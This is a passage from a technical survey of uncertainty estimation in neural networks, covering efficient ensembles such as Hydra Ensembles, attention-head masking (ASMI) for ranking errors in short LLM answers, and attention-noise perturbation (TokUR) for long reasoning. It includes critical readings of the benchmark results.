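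- MIMO (multi-input multi-output) feeds several images into one network at once and has a separate output for each. During training the images differ, so each output learns to ignore the other outputs' images. At test time, Havasi, Jenatton and colleagues (2020), in *Training independent subnetworks for robust prediction*, enter the same image several times and average the outputs.
- Masksembles works like dropout but uses a small, fixed set of masks. Durasov, Bagautdinov and colleagues (2020), in *Masksembles for Uncertainty Estimation*, control how much the masks overlap. With little overlap, the members behave like separate networks.
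- Packed-Ensembles divides a network into narrower ones that share no weights and run side by side.

*Packed-Ensembles for Efficient Uncertainty Estimation* (Laurent, Lafage and colleagues, 2022) compared all four on CIFAR-10, using four ensemble members and the image classifier ResNet-50. The AUROC measures how well confidence separates CIFAR-10 images from photographs of house numbers.

| Method | Parameters | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
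|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single network | 23.5 million | 95.1% | 0.031 | 0.919 |
| BatchEnsemble | 23.6 million | 93.9% | 0.033 | 0.913 |
| MIMO | 23.6 million | 95.4% | 0.030 | 0.908 |
| Masksembles | 23.8 million | 95.3% | 0.019 | 0.922 |
| Packed-Ensembles | 14.6 million | 95.9% | 0.008 | 0.952 |
| Deep ensemble | 94.1 million | 96.0% | 0.008 | 0.947 |

BatchEnsemble and MIMO were no better than a single network at detecting the house numbers, while Packed-Ensembles matched the deep ensemble.

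Laurent and colleagues trained every network from scratch, which would take a lot of compute for a large transformer. Some of these designs also don't suit a pretrained network. An ordinary pretrained network takes one image at a time, so it hasn't learned to separate the multiple images that MIMO takes at once. Packed-Ensembles lacks most of the connections that an ordinary network uses. BatchEnsemble is easier to adapt, because W can come from a pretrained network. Gabetni and colleagues started their BatchEnsemble baseline from a pretrained model, although they list the method among those that need full pretraining.

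### How Hydra Ensembles works

The image classifier ViT-B/16 has 12 layers with 12 attention heads each. For ImageNet, a set of photographs in 1,000 classes, Hydra Ensembles makes three ensemble members from it, each with an average of 8 heads per layer.

1. Choose a different set of heads to remove from each copy of the trained model.
2. Delete those heads' parts of the query, key, value and output matrices.
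3. Fine-tune each copy separately, or skip this step.
4. Place the surviving heads of all three copies side by side in one attention layer. This layer uses grouped connections, so each head receives only its own copy's vectors.
5. Average the feed-forward weights of the three copies, so that all members share one feed-forward part.
6. Run the three members together in one pass and average their predictions.

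Without fine-tuning, the copies have identical feed-forward weights, so averaging them changes nothing. Fine-tuning makes the weights differ, but averaging them did little harm on ImageNet. Accuracy was 80.88% with shared feed-forward weights and 81.00% without, and the AUROC was 0.863 in both cases.

Sharing the feed-forward part saves most of the memory. In a standard layer with vectors of length d, the attention part has 4d² parameters and the feed-forward part has 8d². Three members that each keep two thirds of the heads have 8d² attention parameters in total. With one shared feed-forward part, the merged layer has 16d² parameters, compared with 36d² for three full layers. In 16-bit arithmetic, the merged network took 1.07 times as long to run as a single model.

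There are two ways to choose which heads to prune. Taylor pruning estimates how much removing each head would change the loss, by multiplying each of the head's query, key and value weights by its gradient and averaging the absolute values. It then removes the heads with the lowest averages in each layer. It doesn't need any unfamiliar examples.

The circuit method does need them. A circuit here means a subset of heads that is enough for a particular task. The method switches off one head at a time and scores the remaining model on validation data:

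score = ½ × (accuracy on familiar inputs + AUROC for detecting unfamiliar ones)

It then permanently removes the head whose absence gives the highest score and repeats the process with the remaining heads. For example, if the model has an accuracy of 0.80 and an AUROC of 0.84 without head A, and 0.79 and 0.87 without head B, the scores are 0.82 and 0.83, so the method removes head B. Removing 48 of ViT-B/16's 144 heads this way takes 5,784 evaluations. Gabetni and colleagues also extracted circuits using accuracy alone or AUROC alone.

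Unlike a deep ensemble, the circuit method therefore learns from examples of unfamiliar inputs. For ImageNet, these examples came from the OpenImage-O dataset. The researchers left OpenImage-O out of the final test, but the method still used information that most of the competing methods did not.

### The argument that pruning does more harm on noisy data

Gabetni and colleagues support the circuit method with a proposition about ordinary pruning. Let δ be the change that pruning makes to the parameters. To second order, pruning widens the gap between the loss on noisy data and the loss on clean data by

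g_nᵀδ + ½ δᵀ(H_n − H_c)δ

Here g_n is the gradient of the loss on noisy data, and H_n and H_c are the matrices of second derivatives on noisy and clean data. The proposition states that the gap cannot shrink, under four assumptions:

- The gradient of the loss on clean data is zero before pruning.
- The change δ is small enough for the second-order approximation to hold.
- g_nᵀδ is not negative.
- H_n − H_c is positive definite, which means that the loss curves more steeply on noisy data in every direction.

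In a model with a single weight of 1, pruning sets the weight to 0, so δ = −1. If the curvature is 1 on clean data and 2 on noisy data, the clean loss rises by 0.5. With a noisy gradient of −0.3, the noisy loss rises by 0.3 + 1 = 1.3, so the gap widens by 0.8. With a noisy gradient of 0.8, which breaks the third assumption, the noisy loss rises by only 0.2 and the gap narrows by 0.3.

The conclusion depends mostly on the last two assumptions, because they amount to requiring that neither term is negative. The researchers checked them on ViT-B/16 with Taylor pruning and artificially corrupted images. The value of g_nᵀδ was positive, at 0.37 for ImageNet and 1.19 for CIFAR-100. They could compute only the diagonal of H_n − H_c, which was also positive, but a matrix with a positive diagonal isn't necessarily positive definite. For example, if A = [[1, 2], [2, 1]] and x = (1, −1), then xᵀAx =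 −2. Removing a third of the heads is also a large change, so the approximation may be poor.

The results on real images were mixed. Without fine-tuning, Taylor pruning reduced ImageNet accuracy from 80.7% to 66.5% and the average AUROC from 0.844 to 0.771. The circuit method reduced them less, to 73.6% and 0.819. On CIFAR-100, however, both kinds of pruning raised the AUROC from 0.855 to 0.868 but reduced accuracy.

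After fine-tuning, a single Taylor-pruned model was as accurate as the unpruned one on clean ImageNet images and more accurate on corrupted ones (55.0% against 53.5%), so pruning doesn't necessarily make the final model less robust. On corrupted images, the Taylor-pruned ensemble was also more accurate than the circuit ensemble (56.5% against 54.6%), while the deep ensemble reached 57.1%.

### Results on ImageNet and CIFAR-100

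All the detection tests use the highest probability in the averaged prediction as the score, so they measure whether the ensemble is less confident on unfamiliar inputs, not whether its members disagree more. The deep ensemble for ImageNet consists of three separately pretrained ViT-B/16 models. "Near" images resemble ImageNet's classes more closely than "far" images do.

| Method | Accuracy | NLL | AUROC, near | AUROC, far | AUROC, average |
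|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single model | 80.67% | 0.71 | 0.780 | 0.908 | 0.844 |
| Deep ensemble | 82.19% | 0.65 | 0.788 | 0.922 | 0.855 |
| Packed-Ensembles | 79.23% | 0.78 | 0.763 | 0.902 | 0.833 |
| LoRA ensemble | 80.68% | 0.71 | 0.779 | 0.905 | 0.842 |
| Single model, Taylor pruning | 80.68% | 0.79 | 0.798 | 0.889 | 0.844 |
| Single model, circuit pruning (CircAvg) | 80.22% | 0.77 | 0.810 | 0.904 | 0.857 |
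| Hydra Ensembles, Taylor | 81.20% | 0.75 | 0.805 | 0.902 | 0.854 |
| Hydra Ensembles, circuit | 80.88% | 0.74 | 0.814 | 0.912 | 0.863 |

The circuit version of Hydra Ensembles had the highest average AUROC. It beat the deep ensemble on near-OOD images but not on far-OOD ones. Its accuracy and NLL were worse than the deep ensemble's, and its NLL was even slightly worse than the single model's.

The pruned models also had the advantage of extra training. Gabetni and colleagues fine-tuned them further on a schedule of 120,000 steps, with dropout, label smoothing and stronger distortion of the training images. The ordinary model's fine-tuning schedule had 20,000 steps and none of these additions. The comparison lacks an unpruned model with the same extra training, so we can't tell how much of the gain comes from pruning. Even a single Taylor-pruned model beat the deep ensemble on near images,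 so the extra training may well matter.

On CIFAR-100, Hydra Ensembles had an average AUROC of 0.894, compared with 0.861 for the deep ensemble. The lead comes from one of the five test sets, the handwritten digits of MNIST, where Hydra Ensembles scored 0.760 and the deep ensemble 0.584. On the other four sets, Hydra Ensembles averaged 0.928 and the deep ensemble 0.930. The deep ensemble was also more accurate, at 93.5% against 92.1%.

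### Results on film reviews

In the only text experiment, Gabetni and colleagues trained BERT, an older language model, to classify sentences from film reviews as positive or negative. They used the SST-2 dataset, which has 872 test sentences. Each Hydra member kept half of its attention heads.

| Method | Accuracy | ECE | NLL | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single model | 92.55% | 0.05 | 0.27 | 0.702 |
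| "Deep ensemble" | 93.00% | 0.04 | 0.24 | 0.748 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 92.55% | 0.05 | 0.31 | 0.722 |
| LoRA ensemble | 92.89% | 0.05 | 0.28 | 0.708 |
| CircAvg | 92.78% | 0.05 | 0.33 | 0.750 |
| Hydra Ensembles, Taylor | 93.00% | 0.05 | 0.29 | 0.719 |
| Hydra Ensembles, circuit | 92.55% | 0.04 | 0.24 | 0.776 |

The "deep ensemble" is weaker than the usual kind. To save computation, the researchers put three separately trained classifiers on one shared pretrained BERT. Havasi and colleagues found that image classifiers with a shared body and separate output layers make nearly identical predictions. The ensemble reportedly uses about three times the resources of a single model, which would fit three fine-tuned copies of BERT better than one shared copy. Even if there were three copies, they would all come from the same pretraining run, so beating them doesn't show that Hydra Ensembles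 beats a full ensemble on text.

Hydra Ensembles' lead also depends on the choice of unfamiliar text. It comes from Yelp and Amazon reviews, where Hydra Ensembles' average AUROC was 0.71, against 0.61 for the other method. On the five datasets with other tasks, such as news posts and questions, both methods averaged 0.80. Like the film reviews the model was trained on, Yelp and Amazon reviews express positive or negative opinions, so the model may be right to be confident about many of them.

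### Results without fine-tuning

The third experiment avoids the problem of extra training. It uses OpenCLIP, a model that classifies an image by comparing it with short descriptions such as "A photo of a dog." This is called zero-shot classification because the model needs no training on the dataset being classified. The table shows accuracy, ECE and NLL averaged over nine datasets, and the AUROC for detecting images unlike ImageNet's.

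| Method | Accuracy | ECE | NLL | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unpruned model | 73.65% | 0.0868 | 0.98 | 0.708 |
| Temperature scaling | 73.65% | 0.0403 | 0.90 | 0.708 |
| Taylor pruning | 60.75% | 0.1376 | 1.65 | 0.674 |
| CircAvg | 71.91% | 0.0400 | 0.99 | 0.769 |
| Hydra Ensembles, circuit | 74.00% | 0.0349 | 0.93 | 0.768 |

Taylor pruning severely reduced accuracy, while Hydra Ensembles with circuits slightly improved it. But Taylor pruning removed 24 heads from the image part of the model, and the circuit method removed 24 from the image and text parts together. When Gabetni and colleagues limited the circuit version to the image part, accuracy was still 72.9%, so the location of the removed heads doesn't explain most of the difference in accuracy. The ECE, however, rose to 0.062, well above that of temperature scaling.

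Even with both parts pruned, the calibration advantage of Hydra Ensembles over temperature scaling depends on one dataset. On the satellite images of EuroSAT, the ECE was 0.077 for Hydra Ensembles and 0.155 for temperature scaling. On the other eight datasets, the average ECE was 0.030 for Hydra Ensembles and 0.026 for temperature scaling. Temperature scaling also had the lower NLL overall, at 0.90, and applying it to Hydra Ensembles brought their NLL down to the same value.

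### Choosing heads or combining members

The most informative comparison in these experiments is between Hydra Ensembles and CircAvg, a single model whose heads are chosen using the mean of accuracy and AUROC (hence "Avg"). It gives a rough idea of what combining several members adds.

| AUROC | Unpruned single model | CircAvg | Hydra Ensembles, circuit |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, ViT | 0.844 | 0.857 | 0.863 |
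| CIFAR-100, ViT | 0.855 | 0.898 | 0.894 |
| SST-2, BERT | 0.702 | 0.750 | 0.776 |
| ImageNet, OpenCLIP | 0.708 | 0.769 | 0.768 |
| CIFAR-100, OpenCLIP | 0.820 | 0.833 | 0.817 |

On ImageNet with ViT and on SST-2, CircAvg achieved about two thirds of Hydra Ensembles' total improvement. In the other three rows, it did slightly better than Hydra Ensembles. OpenCLIP provides the cleanest evidence because neither method involved fine-tuning there. Choosing heads raised the ImageNet AUROC by 0.061, and combining three members didn't raise it further. Combining members did, however, raise accuracy from 71.9% to 74.0% and lower the ECE.

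Much of the improvement in detection seems to come from using unfamiliar examples to select heads. Some heads separate familiar from unfamiliar inputs better than others. The circuit method keeps those that help the confidence score, which is closer to training a detector than to sampling from a posterior.

The members do disagree, though, and they disagree more on unfamiliar images. In a further ImageNet experiment, the researchers made each member by removing a random 48 of 100 candidate heads. The average mutual information, which measures the members' disagreement, was 0.05 on familiar images and 0.12 on unfamiliar ones. It increased more in the deep ensemble, from 0.06 to 0.23. When the members had the same heads and differed only in the order of their training data, it was almost zero on both kinds of image, so removing different heads produces disagreement that fine-tuning alone does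 not. The detection results don't use mutual information, so they don't show whether it would identify unfamiliar inputs better than confidence does.

In that experiment, giving the members different heads raised the confidence-based AUROC only from 0.853 to 0.860, and it also raised the ECE from 0.10 to 0.12. Label smoothing and averaging both lower confidence, so these models may have been underconfident. Hydra Ensembles had an ECE of 0.01 in the main ImageNet comparison, which suggests that its calibration depends heavily on training details.

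### From classifiers to text generators

All of these models, including BERT and OpenCLIP, assign labels from a fixed list and do not generate text. A text generator would need a score for a whole sequence of tokens.

The circuit method would also be harder to apply. In a model with 32 layers of 32 heads, removing a third of the heads one at a time would take about 291,000 evaluations on the validation data. Researchers would also have to decide which inputs count as unfamiliar to a model whose training data cover most kinds of text. If the aim is to find wrong answers, it might be better to choose heads by how well the remaining model's uncertainty ranks wrong answers above correct ones.

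Nguyen, Nguyen and Nguyen (2025), in *Structured Pruning for Diverse Best-of-N Reasoning Optimization*, found that removing certain heads from generative language models improved their reasoning, particularly on hard problems. Their method, SPRINT, learns which head to remove for each question. It was more accurate than ordinary best-of-N sampling, which generates several answers and selects one. They measured accuracy, not uncertainty, but if the best head to remove varies between questions, the effect of removing a given head may contain information about the question.

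## Error ranking in short answers: randomly masking attention heads

ASMI (attention-subnetwork mutual information), which Kim and colleagues published in August 2026, switches off random attention heads in a generative model and measures how much its predictions change. It needs no training and starts from a single answer the model has already written.

### Fragile answers

Suppose a model reads a short story about people moving between rooms and has to say where Mary is. Attention heads carry the location from the story to the position where the model writes its answer. If the answer depends on one or two heads, some random masks will change it, even when the unmasked model was confident. Kim and colleagues call such an answer fragile and expect it to be wrong more often.

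In one of their examples, the model confidently answered "bedroom" when the right answer was "garden". Most of the masked copies repeated the mistake, but a minority switched to "garden".

*When the Wrong Key Wins* (2026) points out that a model can repeat the same wrong answer with high probability, which makes it look certain. Sampling several answers from the unmasked model can miss such an error. ASMI can catch it only if some of the masks change the prediction.

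### The algorithm

1. Let the model write an answer greedily, which means taking the most probable token at each step.
2. Choose one layer about 60% of the way through the model. This is the 23rd of 36 layers in Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B, and the 20th of 32 in Llama-2-7B and Mistral-7B.
3. Switch off each of that layer's 32 heads with a probability of 0.15, by setting its output to zero before the output projection.
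4. Run the masked copy over the question and the same answer, and record its probabilities for the next token at every position in the answer. Do this for 40 random masks.
5. At each position, compute the mutual information (MI) of the 40 predictions.
6. Multiply it by 1 − A, where A measures how far the copies agree in meaning.
7. Average the results over the tokens of the answer.

Kim and colleagues call the full procedure Sem-ASMI and the version without step 6 plain ASMI.

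Suppose that 34 masked copies give "bedroom" a probability of 0.95 and "garden" 0.05, while the other six give them 0.2 and 0.8. The averaged prediction is 0.84 for "bedroom", with an entropy of 0.44 nats. The copies' own entropies average 0.24 nats, so the MI is 0.20 nats.

Step 6 lowers the score when the copies' answers differ only in wording. If the two options had been "film" and "movie", with an A of 0.9, the score would have fallen from 0.20 to 0.02.

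The masked copies predict each token from the tokens the unmasked model wrote before it, rather than writing their own answers. A copy that would have begun with another name therefore still predicts the rest of the original one. The later tokens of a name are often easy to predict from the first, so the copies agree on them, and averaging over all the tokens lowers the answer's score. If one token in a ten-token answer scores 0.20 and the others score zero, the answer scores only 0.02.

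#### Why 40 masks

A head that no mask switches off can't contribute to the score. With S masks and a masking probability p, the probability of missing a particular head is (1 − p)^S. The probability of missing at least one of H heads is therefore at most

H × (1 − p)^S

With 32 heads, p = 0.15 and S = 40, this is 32 × 0.0015 = 0.048, just under the 5% limit that Kim and colleagues set. With p = 0.10, they would have needed 62 masks. They didn't raise p above 0.15 because masking too many heads at once could break the model. At 0.15, a mask removes 4.8 heads on average, and about 95% of masks remove eight or fewer. Earlier pruning studies had found little damage from removing up to a quarter of the heads.

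This rule ensures only that each head is off in at least one mask. Any given pair of heads is off together in only 2.25% of masks, so 40 masks miss about 40% of all pairs. If two heads carry the same information and either one is enough, ASMI may not detect that the answer depends on the pair. Covering every pair would take about 410 masks.

However, forty masks give a stable ranking. When Kim and colleagues drew new masks five times for the same 500 questions, the standard deviation of Sem-ASMI's PRR was 0.004, compared with 0.020 for Semantic Entropy, a method based on ten sampled answers.

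#### The top-64 approximation

To avoid computing entropy over the whole vocabulary, ASMI uses only the 64 most probable tokens. On Qwen3-4B, Kim and colleagues checked how much of the probability these tokens covered at the 10% of positions with the highest MI. The tokens covered at least 95% of it on the three datasets with passages, but only 77% on TriviaQA, where the model has to answer from memory.

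They estimated that the missing 4.5% of probability on CoQA contributes at most 0.14 nats of entropy, but this assumes that it all belongs to a single token. Spread evenly over 1,000 tokens, it contributes 0.45 nats, although much of this may cancel out when ASMI subtracts one entropy from the other. A rerun on TriviaQA with 256 tokens is better evidence, and it didn't improve the results.

#### The adaptive version

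Adapt-ASMI adds a gate that adjusts the score using embeddings (numerical representations of meaning) of ten sampled answers, so it no longer has the advantage of needing only one answer. Across the 16 combinations of model and dataset, its PRR never exceeded Sem-ASMI's by more than about 0.02.

### The test

Kim and colleagues tested Qwen3-4B, Qwen3-8B, Llama-2-7B and Mistral-7B, all as base models without instruction tuning. They used four datasets:

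| Dataset | What the model reads | Example question | Solved examples in the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoQA | A story | What color was Cotton? | 0 |
| SQuAD | An encyclopedia passage | Which NFL team represented the AFC at Super Bowl 50? | 0 |
| BabiQA | Artificial sentences about people moving around | Where is John? | 1 |
| TriviaQA | No passage | Who was the man behind The Chipmunks? | 5 |

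They compared ASMI with 17 baselines. Several of these have definitions in Vashurin, Fadeeva and colleagues (2024), *Benchmarking Uncertainty Quantification Methods for Large Language Models with LM-Polygraph*:

- MSP here uses the probability of the whole answer.
- Perplexity also uses the token probabilities, but it averages their logarithms, which corrects for the answer's length.
- Semantic Entropy samples several answers, groups them by meaning and computes the entropy over the groups.
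- SAR also samples answers, but weights them by their similarity instead of sorting them into groups. It gives less weight to irrelevant words.

RAUQ, the strongest baseline in four of the 12 settings with passages, reads the attention weights without changing them. Vazhentsev, Rvanova and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Hallucination Detection for LLMs Using Uncertainty-Aware Attention Heads*, noticed that certain heads usually pay close attention to the preceding token but do so less when the model writes something false. In each layer, RAUQ picks the head with the highest average attention to the preceding token. It then computes a confidence for each token after the first:

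confidence = α × token probability + (1 − α) × attention to the preceding token × that token's confidence

With α = 0.2, a token probability of 0.9 and a confidence of 0.8 for the preceding token, the token's confidence is 0.50 if the attention weight is 0.5 and 0.24 if it is 0.1. RAUQ averages the negative logarithms of these confidences over the answer and takes the highest average among the middle layers. A second version replaces the token probability with a measure based on entropy.

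#### Measuring the ranking

The main measure was PRR, which Goloburda, Vashurin and colleagues (2026), in *Why Don't You Know?*, write as

PRR = (area for the score − area for random rejection) / (area for perfect rejection − area for random rejection)

Each area lies under a curve that shows the average quality of the remaining answers as the user rejects more of them. Suppose four answers, from most to least uncertain, are wrong, right, wrong and right. After one, two and three rejections, the share of right answers among the rest is 67%, 50% and 100%. Perfect rejection would give 67%, 100% and 100%, while random rejection stays at 50% on average. Rejecting by the score gains a total of 67 percentage points over random rejection, and perfect rejection gains 117, so the PRR is 67/117, or 0.57.

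If the user stops after two rejections, the same ranking has a PRR of only 0.25. Goloburda and colleagues stop after rejecting 75% of the answers and Vazhentsev and colleagues after 50%, so PRR values from different papers aren't comparable.

Kim and colleagues judged the quality of each answer with AlignScore, a trained model that compares the answer with a reference. This seems a sound choice. *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models* (Santilli, Goliński and colleagues, 2025) compared seven measures of answer quality with human judgments of 450 answers. AlignScore was among those that agreed best with the human judgments, and its scores didn't depend on the answer's length.

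### Results

The table shows nine of the 16 combinations. The last column compares the best of the three ASMI versions with the best of the 17 baselines and gives a 95% interval.

| Dataset and model | MSP | Semantic Entropy | Strongest baseline | Sem-ASMI | Adapt-ASMI | Difference in PRR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoQA, Qwen3-4B | 0.45 | 0.46 | 0.47 (RAUQ, entropy) | 0.52 | 0.53 | +0.056 (0.035 to 0.076) |
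| CoQA, Mistral-7B | 0.52 | 0.54 | 0.54 (Semantic Entropy) | 0.53 | 0.54 | +0.002 (−0.018 to 0.021) |
| SQuAD, Qwen3-8B | 0.35 | 0.45 | 0.50 (LUQ, based on sampling) | 0.40 | 0.40 | −0.098 (−0.138 to −0.059) |
| SQuAD, Mistral-7B | 0.65 | 0.80 | 0.83 (RAUQ, entropy) | 0.83 | 0.84 | +0.010 (−0.003 to 0.023) |
| BabiQA, Qwen3-4B | 0.48 | 0.54 | 0.63 (SAR) | 0.66 | 0.66 | +0.030 (−0.014 to 0.072) |
| BabiQA, Qwen3-8B | 0.76 | 0.74 | 0.76 (MSP) | 0.78 | 0.79 | +0.037 (0.005 to 0.072) |
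| BabiQA, Llama-2-7B | 0.58 | 0.50 | 0.58 (MSP) | 0.27 | 0.29 | −0.295 (−0.365 to −0.228) |
| TriviaQA, Qwen3-4B | 0.72 | 0.72 | 0.72 (RAUQ, entropy) | 0.66 | 0.66 | −0.060 (−0.073 to −0.048) |
| TriviaQA, Mistral-7B | 0.78 | 0.78 | 0.80 (SAR) | 0.78 | 0.78 | −0.012 (−0.026 to 0.003) |

The best ASMI version tied with or beat the strongest baseline in eight of the 12 settings with passages. Its lead was statistically significant on CoQA with both Qwen models and on BabiQA with Qwen3-8B. It was significantly worse in the other four.

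Choosing the best method after seeing the results favors both the ASMI versions and the baselines, but it favors the baselines more because there are 17 of them. On BabiQA with Qwen3-8B, for example, the best ASMI version was the plain one, with a PRR of 0.80.

A fairer comparison is between Sem-ASMI and Semantic Entropy, which Kim and colleagues chose as their main reference before running the significance test. Sem-ASMI was significantly better in five of the 12 settings, significantly worse in two and tied in five. Four of the five wins were with the Qwen models on CoQA and BabiQA. With Llama-2 and Mistral on the same two datasets, Sem-ASMI tied three times and lost once by a large margin. The advantage may depend on the model family.

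The remaining win, with Llama-2 on SQuAD, is hard to interpret. Of the model's answers, 28.5% were blank, and wrong answers were much shorter than right ones (7.0 against 12.7 tokens on average). MSP gives short answers a high probability because it multiplies fewer token probabilities, so it often ranked these wrong answers as the most certain. Its PRR was only 0.18. Sem-ASMI scored 0.69 and Semantic Entropy 0.47, but perplexity scored higher than both, at 0.73.

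Perplexity is also a useful comparison on the rest of SQuAD:

| SQuAD, PRR | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-8B | Llama-2-7B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 0.32 | 0.35 | 0.18 | 0.65 |
| Perplexity | 0.27 | 0.40 | 0.73 | 0.81 |
| Sem-ASMI | 0.29 | 0.40 | 0.69 | 0.83 |

Sem-ASMI always scored close to perplexity on this dataset, so most of its advantage over MSP here probably comes from averaging over tokens and not from masking heads. CoQA gives better evidence for masking, because Sem-ASMI beat perplexity there on all four models, by 0.02 to 0.10. But the discount for similar meanings accounted for 0.04 to 0.06 of its PRR, so plain ASMI was close to perplexity on two of the models.

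Kim and colleagues also argue that RAUQ's good results come from entropy rather than attention, because its entropy version usually did better than the original. But the entropy version also beat average token entropy on CoQA and SQuAD with every model. On CoQA with Qwen3-4B, for example, it scored 0.47 against 0.40. So something in RAUQ's formula besides entropy seems to help.

#### The choice of layer

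Kim and colleagues tried masking layers at 60%, 70%, 80% and 90% of the model's depth and chose 60% because it had the best average PRR. They made this choice on the same data that they used for the results, but when they chose the depth on a random half of the data, they got 60% in 99.3% of 1,000 trials.

The average changed little with depth, but some individual results changed a lot. On BabiQA with Qwen3-4B, Sem-ASMI's PRR was 0.66 at 60% depth, 0.38 at 80% and 0.64 at 90%. BabiQA answers are single words, so the effect of one layer isn't averaged out over other tokens. A user with a new model or task would need labelled answers to check that the chosen layer works.

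### Reading an answer and recalling one

Kim and colleagues expected ASMI to work when the answer is in the prompt and to fail when the model has to recall it. In the first case, attention heads must retrieve the answer from the passage. *Query-Focused Retrieval Heads Improve Long-Context Reasoning and Re-ranking* (2025) describes a small group of "retrieval heads" that do this. To find them, researchers hide a short answer in a long irrelevant text and count how many of the answer's tokens each head copies. A head counts as copying a token if it attends most strongly to that token while the model writes it.

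Much of a model's factual knowledge seems to be in its feed-forward layers, and attention heads extract it. Masking heads disturbs this extraction whether the stored fact is right or wrong. Later ablations of single heads confirm that predictions can still change a great deal, but these changes are a weaker sign of whether the answer is correct.

The TriviaQA results fit this expectation. Sem-ASMI scored 0.04 to 0.06 below MSP with both Qwen models and Llama-2, and about the same as MSP with Mistral. The truncation to 64 tokens didn't cause the gap, because Sem-ASMI was still 0.041 below MSP with 256 tokens (95% interval 0.025 to 0.055).

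Besides the missing passage, TriviaQA differs from the other datasets in ways such as the number of solved examples in the prompt. MSP also already did well on it, with a PRR of at least 0.70, which left less room for improvement. The smaller room for improvement can't be the whole explanation, because ASMI improved on an MSP score of 0.76 on BabiQA.

To separate the effect of the passage from other differences, Kim and colleagues ran 5,000 SQuAD questions with and without their passages:

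| SQuAD questions | Average AlignScore | Sem-ASMI's PRR minus MSP's | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| With the passage | 0.867 | −0.034 | −0.078 to 0.010 |
| Without the passage | 0.109 | −0.054 | −0.088 to −0.021 |

Only the second deficit is statistically significant, and Kim and colleagues take this to confirm the boundary. But the two deficits differ by just 0.020 and their intervals overlap widely, so this difference in significance doesn't show that removing the passage made ASMI worse relative to MSP. Most answers were wrong without the passage, which also makes the two conditions harder to compare. The contrast between CoQA and TriviaQA is therefore stronger evidence than this experiment, even though the two datasets contain different questions.

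#### Related evidence

No independent group seems to have replicated ASMI yet. *The Map of Misbelief* (Hajji, Bouguerra and Arnez, 2025) reports the closest related test, which compared uncertainty methods on two kinds of error in six instruction-tuned models with roughly 7 to 12 billion parameters. Some questions asked for facts from memory or about things that don't exist. Others came with passages that contradicted common knowledge, contradicted themselves or didn't contain the answer. Semantic Entropy was best on the first kind, and versions of RAUQ were best on the second.

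The attention signal may not be responsible for this result, although it looks like the same boundary. On self-contradictory passages with Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct, the AUROC was 0.47 for Semantic Entropy, 0.50 for perplexity, 0.71 for the original RAUQ and 0.72 for a version that averages attention over all earlier tokens. A token's attention weights add up to 1, so with 500 earlier tokens this average can't exceed 0.002, wherever the model attends. The attention term in RAUQ's formula therefore almost disappears, leaving perplexity plus an amount that depends on the number of tokens. This amount is zero for a one-token answer and 90% of its maximum for a ten-token answer, so the improvement over perplexity may come from answer length. Hajji and colleagues also tuned α on the same benchmarks.

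Results from Goloburda and colleagues show that MSP is hard to beat on recalled facts, even with sampling. They averaged PRR over five models, including Llama-3.3-70B and GPT-4.1, on questions with one right answer and no passage. MSP scored 0.580, Semantic Entropy 0.589 and the best method, Semantic Density, 0.644. ASMI's failure to beat MSP on TriviaQA is therefore less unusual than it might seem, but scoring clearly below MSP is still a drawback.

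When the questions had several right answers, those three scores fell to 0.417, 0.429 and 0.392. ASMI might have the same problem, because masked copies can give different right answers, such as "camel" and "lizard", and the discount for similar meanings wouldn't remove that disagreement.

### The Llama-2 exception on BabiQA

BabiQA answers come directly from the prompt, so ASMI should work on them. With Llama-2-7B, it failed badly:

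| BabiQA | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-8B | Llama-2-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average MI, right answers | 0.014 | 0.017 | 0.002 |
| Average MI, wrong answers | 0.022 | 0.045 | 0.002 |
| AUROC, ASMI | 0.77 | 0.86 | 0.60 |
| AUROC, MSP | 0.68 | 0.86 | 0.75 |

Masking heads hardly changed Llama-2's predictions, so right and wrong answers had the same tiny MI. Masking at the other three depths didn't solve the problem. Kim and colleagues conclude that the model is too robust to this kind of masking. They suggest that a very low average MI, which users could check without labelled answers, could be a sign that ASMI won't work. So far this is a guess based on one case, which they examined after seeing the result.

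Robustness may also be only part of the explanation. Average token entropy, which involves no masking, had a PRR of only 0.30 in this setting, compared with 0.58 for MSP. Whatever made entropy a poor predictor of Llama-2's errors may have affected ASMI too, since MI is a difference between two entropies.

### Base models and short answers

Kim and colleagues used base models because instruction tuning changes what individual heads do, which would have complicated their analysis. But most people use tuned models, which tend to be more overconfident. ASMI might be more useful on tuned models if masking heads still changes their confident mistakes, or less useful if tuning makes the masked copies repeat those mistakes. Vazhentsev and colleagues tested RAUQ on two tuned models, Llama-3.1-8B Instruct and GPT-OSS 20B, and it had the best average PRR among the methods they compared.

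The answers were also short, at most about 20 tokens on CoQA and one word on BabiQA. In a long chain of reasoning, one wrong step among hundreds of tokens would barely change an average over the whole text.

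## Error ranking in long reasoning: random noise in attention weights

TokUR (token-level uncertainty estimation for reasoning), by Zhang and colleagues, is designed for long solutions. It creates perturbed copies of the model by adding random noise to attention weights, whereas ASMI switches off whole heads. TokUR adds up the token scores instead of averaging them. Neither method needs training.

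### From tokens to whole answers

Ideally, one would compute the entropy over all possible answers to a question. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10 to the power of 1,500 sequences of 300 tokens, so nobody can list them. The chain rule of entropy splits the problem up by position:

H(answer | question) = Σ H(token t | question, tokens before t)

But each term is still an average over every possible beginning of the answer. TokUR instead uses only the answer that the model has written. At each position, it computes the total, aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty of the next token given the text so far. It then sums each of the three over the answer.

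### How TokUR adds the noise

1. Let the unperturbed model write an answer.
2. Factorise every query and key matrix by singular value decomposition, W0 = U diag(d) Vᵀ.
3. Keep the first eight columns of U, the output directions in which the matrix acts most strongly, and call them U′.
4. Draw a matrix ε with eight columns, in which every entry is independent Gaussian noise with a standard deviation σ of 0.1.
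5. Use W = W0 + U′εᵀ as the perturbed matrix.
6. Compute the token scores from five such samples.

The noise family comes from TFB, but TokUR applies it to pretrained weights instead of an adapter.

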